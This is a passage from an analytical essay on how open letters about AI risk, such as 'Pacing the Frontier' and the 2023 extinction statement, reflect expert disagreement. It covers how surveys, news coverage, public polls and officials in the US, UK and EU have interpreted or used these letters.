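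Readers also tend to give famous people more weight than their expertise justifies. Zvi observes that "a lot more than 4% of the biggest names signed." Senior scientists probably know more than average about what the next models will be able to do, but not necessarily about the international agreements the letter asks the government to help bring about. Researchers at University College London who surveyed thousands of AI researchers complained that the range of views in the field is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). They also found more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. If that is right, the people who sound surest in public may not represent what the field thinks.

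### Experts who speak with one voice

An expert panel can hide its disagreements more thoroughly than the organiser of an open letter can, though readers who distrust open letters may trust a panel more because its members have discussed the evidence with each other. John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how geneticists drafting a consensus statement for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956 decided on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. According to Miller's summary, the geneticists disagreed considerably about which doses were safe, but the published statement concealed this.

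Beatty found two motives, neither of which has anything to do with how much radiation is safe. The geneticists feared that if they seemed divided, physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

A list of signatures can hide disagreement that would matter to a reader. Suppose five experts put the highest safe dose at 2, 4, 10, 20 and 50 units respectively, and they agree to recommend 10. Two of them believe that dose is unsafe, but a reader who sees all five signatures will assume that all five consider it safe.

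There is a case for experts keeping their disagreements out of a joint statement. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty's comparison with parents who disagree about how to bring up a child but put their differences aside, because consistent advice is supposed to be better for the child. An expert panel may think consistent advice is better for the public too. Hospitals and factories need one limit, and if every expert published her own, an employer who wanted to save money could pick the highest.

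This is a good argument for making one recommendation, but not for hiding the estimates behind it, because the geneticists could have recommended a single dose and printed the range as well. The comparison with parents is also weak, because a government that sets a radiation limit has to weigh the cost of a lower limit against the lives it might save, and it can't do this properly unless it knows how uncertain the scientists are. The geneticists' wish to keep physicists out protected their own position and may or may not have benefited the public.

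People can also hide that they disagree with their own public statements. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The geneticists, by contrast, hid their doubts to seem more united. Coxon's claim is one former employee's account, and outsiders can't check what anyone told him in private.

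### Asking people who might disagree

Researchers can address selection bias by choosing a group of experts first, asking all of them the same question, and counting those who disagree. These surveys have selection problems too, but readers can usually see them.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the results, which appeared only in September 2026. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 answers. The median respondent saw a 10% chance, up from 5% a year earlier, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of this question, 51% of respondents put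 the chance at 10% or more.

We know how many researchers were invited to take the survey, which we don't know for most open letters, but the response rate was low. On these figures, the share of all invited researchers who would have answered 10% or more could be anything from about 5% to about 95%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the previous round describes several steps taken to reduce this problem and notes that University College London's survey had a response rate of only 4%. AI Impacts was defending its own work, but the response rates are easy to compare. Some people also refuse to take part because of the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined because he disliked how AI Impacts framed its questions. People who are sceptical of such risks may well be more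 likely than others to decline for this reason.

The December 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts used. "Pacing the Frontier" has the opposite bias, since hardly anyone outside those companies could sign it. If both groups express concern, a reader can be more confident that the concern isn't peculiar to one of them.

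The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of people. The philosopher Steve Fuller doubts that agreement in a poll shows much, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way and could get a different level of agreement by rephrasing it. For example, AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two events sound much alike, and the group could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

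Different questions also explain why surveys seem to disagree about extinction:

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | How likely is human extinction or a similar loss of power from AI? | Median 10% |
| University College London | About 4,250 | What worries you most about AI? | Malicious use 11%, misuse 10%, misinformation 9%, jobs 7%, threat to human existence 3% |
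| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | What is the main risk of the next ten years? | Misuse by people 37.9%, effects on the economy and institutions 28.2%, AI with the wrong goals 20.4% |

The 3% in the second row shows that extinction was few researchers' main concern, which a reader could not have guessed from the headlines about the extinction statement. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* takes the figure as a clear corrective to media hype about extinction. That is only partly right, because a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. She would sign the extinction statement and also be among the 97% who named some other worry.

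A survey by Cybernews, an online publication, comes closest to addressing whether people with different reasons share a conclusion. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 39.2% wanted frontier development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. In November, Sandle (2026) also reported, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, a figure probably based on the same survey.

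More than half therefore wanted AI to slow down or pause, although no single risk was the main one for as many as 40%. Playtech doesn't break down the answers on pace by main risk, but about 56 people wanted to slow down or pause, and only 21 named AI with the wrong goals as the main risk. So at least about 35 people wanted a slower pace but did not name uncontrolled AI as the main risk. A letter about losing control of AI would not have stated the main concern of most people who wanted a slower pace.

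The sample is small, though. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the true share in favour of slowing or pausing could easily be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so "more than half" isn't certain. Respondents could also be both worried and optimistic. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century, while nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good.

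### Statements with the reasons attached

US Supreme Court justices can write concurring opinions and join only parts of an opinion, so lawyers can count how many justices support each reason as well as the result.

Sometimes a majority of the justices agree on a result, but no single reason for it has a majority. In 1977 the Court told lower courts that in such cases they should follow the narrowest ground any justice in the majority had relied on. This works when one reason is contained in another. If two justices think the government may always ban a certain weapon and three think it may do so only in wartime, all five accept a ban in wartime. The rule wouldn't help with the three blocs, because someone who fears misinformation and someone who fears loss of control have no narrower reason in common. But if the blocs wrote separate opinions, readers would know this and could work out the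 70% as well as the 84%.

A thousand concurring opinions would be unreadable, so the practice suits small groups. A long report or paper instead gives the reader the evidence itself. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and a careful reader can trace an argument back to the studies behind it. The same is true of the multi-author paper of September 2026 on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI faster and faster. The names matter less here because the reader can check the work. However, she usually can't tell which authors doubted which chapter, and they may have settled their differences the way Beatty's geneticists did.

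Individual testimony covers fewer people than a list of signatures but shows more about what each one believes. After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. Either man could sign the extinction statement, but their signatures wouldn't show that Irving's estimate might be five times Nanda's.

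The interviews also give some idea of the speakers' motives. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. When asked whether such warnings are marketing, Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

Twelve people can't represent a whole industry, and Palisade doesn't claim that they do. It found them through its own contacts, safety staff are over-represented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something to say. It had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it had a reason to prefer speakers who share his fears. But viewers know all this before they start, so they can discount what they hear accordingly. Anyone who wants to discount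 the names on "Pacing the Frontier" in the same way has to guess whom the organisers asked.

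## How have the press and the public read letters on AI risk?

Most people who have heard of an open letter have probably read a news report about it rather than the letter itself. A journalist has to describe hundreds of signatories in a headline and an opening sentence, so he or she usually attributes one message to all of them, and sometimes one motive.

### From a mixed list to a single voice

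New Lines Magazine introduced the pause letter by quoting its questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, but left out the ones about propaganda and jobs. It also said the letter asked for "an immediate halt to AI development", although the pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. MIT News reported that few of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec reached feared that machines would take over, but readers of the magazine's account could easily conclude that everyone who signed did. The Future of Life Institute has little reason to complain, since it wrote the two alarming questions and must have expected journalists to quote them.

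Two months later, the headline over Roose's report in the New York Times attributed the extinction statement to "Industry Leaders", and his first sentence described them as warning about technology they were building themselves. That was true of Sam Altman and the other company heads, but not of Bill McKibben, an environmentalist, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted the industry to stop. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* made a joke of the same idea, but the first two signatories it named were Yoshua Bengio, a professor, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google so that he could speak freely. The statement also made no demand, so the signatories had not begged for anything.

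"Pacing the Frontier" is the easiest case to check, because its signatories asked only for tools to pace AI, not for a slowdown. For CNN, Gold (2026) began *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* by reporting that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development, and quoted the actual request in her second paragraph. Business Today made the same mistake in its headline, *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The Australian Computer Society's magazine wrote that the signatories had "begged" for a slowdown. Washenko's (2026) headline for Engadget, *AI Company Employees Petition US Government For Regulation*, suggests new rules for companies, which the signatories had not requested either.

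Other journalists came much closer. The headlines in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, made clear that the signatories wanted the means to control AI's pace. Metz and Ghaffary wrote in their Bloomberg report, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that the effort would help set the pace "if needed", but the Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, ran the report under a headline that left out this condition.

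The journalists who wrote "slowdown" had some reason to. Altman suggested on a podcast the same day that companies might have to pace development, and Anthropic told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow it". AI companies also would not need an international effort to go faster. Still, the word misrepresents a signatory such as Dean Ball, who did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Two weeks later, an opinion writer in Deseret News (2026) described the letter as one in a series of calls to "put the brakes on AI".

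One correction overstated the signatories' opposition to a pause. For Fortune, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the moment, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories: "they don't want a pause". That summary fits one signatory from OpenAI, who was "not in favor of stopping", much better than it fits another, Micah Carroll, who had written that people might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, in the near future.

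A journalist can also quote the letter accurately and still give readers a milder idea than some signatories intended. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that break out of a test environment, while signatories meant machines that outcompete humanity. Zvi, who quotes him, agrees that the phrase is deliberately as ambiguous as possible, but thinks this was the right choice.

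### What readers thought the letters were for

Some readers took the signatories at their word. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that bitterly rival companies had reached a strong consensus in "Pacing the Frontier", and that people should treat it as a warning. Wildeford said it read almost like "a call for help". Others looked for a hidden motive, especially when heads of AI companies had signed.

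Some press coverage treated warnings about AI risk as marketing. Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) recalled columnist Brian Merchant's argument from that March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power helps someone in Sam Altman's position sell it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* shortened this to "The paranoia is the marketing." Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in its headline that the extinction statement might be more of the same hype. HeraldNet's column *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* cited an earlier example, in which DeepMind's founders spoke openly about the existential threat while successfully seeking money from investors more than a decade before.

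The precedent shows that such talk does not put investors off, but it doesn't show that the founders were insincere, since people can believe a warning and also profit from it. Robert O'Callahan, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", suspects that critics look for ulterior motives partly out of fear, because it would be disturbing if people really believed that things were this serious. "Well, we do and it is disturbing," he writes. He is guessing at his critics' motives, with no better support than they have for their guesses about his. Hinton's case is stronger evidence of sincerity, since he had given up his job at Google and had no product to promote. But the critics were mostly talking about company heads such as Altman, whose sincerity can't be inferred from Hinton's.

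*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction produced the boom in AI. It proposes the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted interest and investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

**Shaping regulation.** The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz compared the extinction statement to the strategy of social media companies such as Facebook, which asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the laws. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas points out that the signatories had lobbied policymakers to focus on reducing risk instead of calling for a pause in development. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute says that OpenAI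 phrased its calls for regulation carefully, always including a qualifier, such as a threshold for very powerful models, that exempted everything the company already sold.

West's test is too broad, however, because it also catches the pause letter, which had a threshold that exempted every product on the market even though its main target was OpenAI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wanted the government to begin with more transparency about how companies train their most advanced systems and use them internally, which would burden his own employer. This doesn't completely refute the charge, because a large company can afford reporting duties that might ruin a small one. West and Kantrowitz feared that AI companies would gain too much influence over governments. Other critics had the opposite fear, that governments would gain too much power over the companies, and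 according to Zvi they condemned even preparations for cooperation as "international tyranny".

By September 2026, some critics doubted that the AI companies were sincere about slowing down at all. Shultz (2026) made this complaint in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*.

Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* attributed the pause letter to longtermists, who believe we have a moral duty to ensure humanity's survival for the sake of the many people who could live in the future. The philosopher Émile Torres told the magazine that longtermists had hyped artificial general intelligence as a saviour until billionaires funded it, and were now "freaking out" at the speed of progress. Torres also complained that the letter left out social justice and the harm companies had already done, and cited the low wages of Kenyan contractors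 who had reviewed graphic content for OpenAI.

Torres is right about the text, but Alan Winfield, who signed the letter, was himself angry about this treatment of content moderators. A critic can infer something about an organisation's philosophy from a letter it drafted, but not much about the people who signed it for their own reasons.

Many critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial, reports that the editorial argued people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essayist in Undark predicted that action on extinction risk would consist of vague papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to friendly laboratories. The essayist said this would take very little compared with the effort needed to reverse AI's effects on workers,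 equality and the environment.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already said that present harms need attention too. That makes his own view clear but doesn't answer the charge of distraction, which is about the effect on everyone else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that some distraction is possible, for instance if people describe the risk very abstractly and openly play down present harms. Whether this happens depends on what readers do, which researchers can partly test.

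### Experiments on the distraction charge

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The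 table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-values include a correction because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would seem to succeed by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
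| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly. The one exception was the rating of impact in the second study, which dropped by 0.42 points. Its P-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, which signatories of the 2019 *Nature* commentary would not accept as sufficient reason to ignore the drop. A better reason to doubt it is that it did not recur in the third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms above existential risks for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

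These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly without having to choose between them. A legislator who spends a month on extinction risk has a month less for other things, and a foundation cannot grant the same money twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individual people but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented present harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's results therefore do not refute Mitchell's objection to the pause letter, which was mostly about priorities of this kind.

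### What the polls measured

Pollsters have asked Americans about the letters' conclusions since the first week after publication. YouGov (2023) asked a very large sample about the proposed pause, and tested different wordings a few days later. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people about the extinction statement within days of its publication. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) and Portfolio's *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inteligenciától* (2023) both report a poll by the AI Policy Institute that summer. The Egyptian outlet El Balad (2026) reports a 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

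| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support for a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", after a sentence about the pause letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens, in three groups | The same pause, (a) with no mention of the letter, (b) with the original sentence, (c) with critics' objections added | Support (a) 57%, (b) 61%, (c) 60% |
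| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Agreement with the extinction statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Agreement with the extinction statement; preferred speed of development | 70% agree; 72% slower, 8% faster |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Americans | What should happen to the development of powerful AI | 30% pause and 47% slow down while people assess its safety, 14% present pace, 5% faster |
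| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These figures don't show how many people had heard of a letter. YouGov described the pause letter to its respondents before asking about it, and Rethink Priorities showed its respondents the extinction statement, so people who had never heard of either could still answer. YouGov's second poll suggests that mentioning the letter made little difference to people's answers. Support was only four points lower when the question left out the letter and its thousand technology leaders, and with about 330 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance.

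A comparison by Rethink Priorities comes closest to a study of opinion before and after a letter. It asked people in mid-April 2023 how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, and repeated the question in June, a few days after the extinction statement. The share who answered "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no change. Other news about AI appeared between the surveys, so the statement may not have caused even this small shift. The question was also only about worry, and someone could learn of the statement without worrying more.

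People can also support a letter's conclusion without accepting its reasons. In YouGov's first poll, 69% supported the pause but only 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. So at least 23% of the sample, a third of the pause's supporters, wanted it without having that fear, as did some of the letter's signatories. The true share is probably larger, since some of the concerned 46% must have opposed the pause or been undecided.

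Support for the extinction statement is just as hard to interpret. Although 59% agreed with it, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%. The median was 15% and the average 26%. People can reasonably want governments to reduce a risk of 1%. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, however, which offered answers in words instead of percentages, an estimated 66% had thought extinction "not at all likely". The difference between the surveys suggests that many people had no settled estimate and that their answers depended on the form of the question.

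Rethink Priorities later asked a new sample to explain their answers, and coded the replies of the 31% who disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common theme in these replies was that other problems matter more (36%). Some 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said AI was not a threat yet, with some overlap between themes. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Such people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and might well support measures against the risks of AI. The comparison probably helped the Center for AI Safety get newspapers' attention, but it also gave members of the public another reason to disagree. Rethink Priorities did not code the replies of people who agreed, so nobody knows how far their reasons differed.

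The AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement with the same sentence six weeks after Rethink Priorities found 59%, but it surveyed voters rather than all adults, and other questions in its poll may have influenced the answers. AI Impacts, which compared several polls from 2023, warns that the Institute campaigns for caution about AI and that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda. It also reports that 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research in one of the Institute's polls, well below the 72% who wanted slower development. In a Rethink Priorities poll, 51% of people who had first read arguments on both sides favoured a pause on AI research. Support for slowing AI can therefore fall from a clear majority to about half when pollsters ask about a stricter measure or present the objections.

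Agreement also does not mean that people will act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that the public should demand rules for AI, questions whether messages about extinction can build the movement needed. Rethink Priorities' June figures support that doubt, because 68% of respondents worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all.

By autumn 2026 most of the public wanted AI to slow down, for several reasons. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% favoured slowing or pausing the development of powerful systems until people could assess their safety, and 73% were concerned about a future threat to human survival. But 69% thought it important that the United States keep competing with China, so at least 46% held that view while also favouring a slowdown or pause. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high importance to keeping AI under human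 control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press but said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

None of the questions reported from these two polls concerns the request in "Pacing the Frontier". People who want a slowdown now would presumably welcome tools for one, but many of the 14% who are content with the present pace might too. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic was content with the pace when he signed. The poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* likewise measured support for a prohibition, not knowledge of the statement.

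No published experiment seems to have tested whether people trust a letter less when they learn that its signatories disagree. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by showing all participants "Pacing the Frontier" and also showing half of them the comments by Hadfield and by Leo Gao, who thinks survival depends on a slowdown. Those participants might trust the letter less because the two contradict each other, or more because people with such different views made the same request.

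## How have governments and legislators used letters on AI risk?

In 2023, most officials who commented on the pause letter or the extinction statement agreed that AI deserved attention, then recommended something they were already working on.

Organisers may count any official response as a success, but a response can support three quite different claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An official mentioned the letter | A speech, transcript or document that names or quotes it |
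| The letter changed the agenda | Hearings, meetings or drafting that began after publication, with no other event to explain them |
| The letter changed a decision | A plan, bill or budget from before publication that differs from what officials finally did, and some record of why |

Mentions are easy to find. These are the main ones from 2023:

| Who responded, and to what | What they took up | What they dropped | Policy they attached it to |
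|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, to the pause letter | The need for rules, on mostly different grounds | The pause | Its own ethics recommendation of 2021 |
| White House, to the pause letter | "A number of challenges", which it did not name | The pause | Its blueprint for an AI bill of rights of 2022 |
| Members of the European Parliament, to the pause letter | Some of the concerns, and the need for attention | The pause and the "more alarmist statements" | Rules for large models, and a global summit |
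| White House, to the extinction statement | The idea that AI has risks | Extinction | None in particular |
| Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, to the extinction statement | The whole sentence | Any further discussion of extinction | The EU's AI Act, an expert panel, and computing power for start-ups |
| Rishi Sunak, British Prime Minister, to the extinction statement | The whole sentence | Its urgency | A testing institute and a global summit |

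### Answering a letter with an existing policy

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, responded to the pause letter on 30 March 2023. It called on governments to immediately implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, Fox News reported. All 193 member states had adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

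UNESCO wanted rules for its own reasons. It highlighted discrimination and stereotyping, which the pause letter does not list among the dangers, and also mentioned disinformation, privacy and the environment. It did not mention nonhuman minds or loss of control. Its tone was supportive, but it also disagreed with the signatories. They wanted time to write new safety protocols, whereas UNESCO maintained that its Recommendation already provided all the necessary safeguards, which, if true, would have made a pause pointless.

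On the same day, a Fox News correspondent asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the letter. She said it raised challenges that the administration's blueprint already addressed, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. The blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. None concerns how fast companies should develop AI. When the correspondent read Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, Jean-Pierre laughed and referred him to "a comprehensive process" already under way.

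"We have seen the letter," she said, but nothing in her answers suggests that anyone at the White House had changed their plans. The following Tuesday, a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen. Could be," he replied, as Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

Two months later, Jean-Pierre answered a question about the extinction statement with a stock line that happened to match its wording. She said that to seize the opportunities of AI "we must first mitigate its risks", which sounded more like agreement because the statement begins with the word "mitigating". Biden had posted almost the same sentence on 4 May, nearly four weeks before the statement appeared. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* (2023) reproduces his post.

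### The European legislators' reply

In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) answered the pause letter with a joint statement. All were working on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and they came from five political groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservatives. They wrote that they shared "some of the concerns" in the letter and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not say which, so a reader can't tell whether they considered mass unemployment, for instance, a fair concern or an alarmist one. This probably made it easier for politicians from five groups to sign.

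They did agree with what they called the letter's core message, the need for "significant political attention". That is a generous summary, since the letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes the same sentence with "significant political action" instead, perhaps from an earlier version. The difference matters because politicians can give a subject attention without acting on it.

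The legislators promised rules in the AI Act for foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to many uses. They asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit, and asked companies to make their models safer and be more open with regulators. They came closest to asking for a pause when they requested "restraint" from "other countries, including non-democratic ones". They asked democracies only to reflect on how to govern the technology and support its development, although an American laboratory had built GPT-4.

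It is unclear whether the pause letter changed what the legislators did. Fox News reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed serious political attention. "Another" suggests that he had already noticed several. The twelve legislators wrote that powerful AI, and the public's sudden access to it, had prompted them to "pause and reflect" on their work, and they mentioned the letter only after that.

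The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains special rules for general-purpose models, but national governments had already added provisions on such models to their version of the bill in December 2022, three months before the pause letter. The letter may have helped Parliament's negotiators argue for stricter rules. Showing that it did would require their drafts from before and after its publication, and some record of what changed their minds.

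Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was delighted with the reply. When Reuters asked him about the charge of alarmism, he said, "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing." He added that a key goal of the letter was to bring discussion of regulation into the mainstream. By that standard, it had succeeded with these twelve. But their reasons differed from the letter's, and they had also replaced its only urgent demand with others of their own.

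### Two leaders quote the same sentence

On the day the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, Sunak said he wanted to reassure people that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, contrasted the warning with the government's light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach, announced in March. A week later Sunak appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023).

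In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that October, Sunak (2023) quoted the full sentence, then told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk at the moment and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be very serious and because "so many of the biggest developers" were themselves warning of them. So the list of signatories affected his argument at least as much as the sentence did.

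Sunak concluded that Britain should not "rush to regulate", because nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". He also said he would propose an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at the following week's summit at Bletchley Park.

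Six weeks earlier, von der Leyen (2023) had quoted the same sentence in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament, but she drew nearly the opposite conclusion about legislation and urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also wanted a panel like the one on climate change. She announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers, though someone who fears extinction from AI might not think this would reduce the risk.

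Her reasons were partly economic. She raised AI in a part of the speech about making life easier for business, after labour shortages and inflation, and called the AI Act "pro-innovation". She also wanted Europe to lead the world in making rules for AI. Three days earlier, at a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, von der Leyen (2023), in *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, had found it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking politicians to regulate. Some of them, including Sam Altman, were asking for regulation, though not in the extinction statement.

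Sunak and von der Leyen could both quote the sentence sincerely because it contains nothing for or against new laws. It gave each expert support for a policy that suited their own politics.

The extinction statement can't have caused the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier, after a promise von der Leyen made before taking office. But the timing is consistent with the statement having had some influence on Britain's AI summit and institute. Sunak's government had set up a £100 million taskforce on AI in April, five weeks before the statement. It announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, and the institute in October.

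But Sunak had met the heads of leading AI companies the week before the statement, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. The same company heads then signed the statement, so it is hard to tell what its publication added to a private conversation with its most powerful signatories. It may have made a summit easier to defend in public, though only Sunak and his advisers know whether they needed that help.

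### Official responses in 2026

The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition, which no major government has adopted so far. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the statement, but in September 2026 the Trump administration used the words "Super Intelligence" in the names of an agreement with companies and a series of talks with China. The shared word is very weak evidence that the statement influenced the administration, because AI companies had already used it for years.

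"Pacing the Frontier" was addressed only to the US government, but OpenAI and Anthropic responded first. OpenAI posted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic pointed to its own research on self-improving AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

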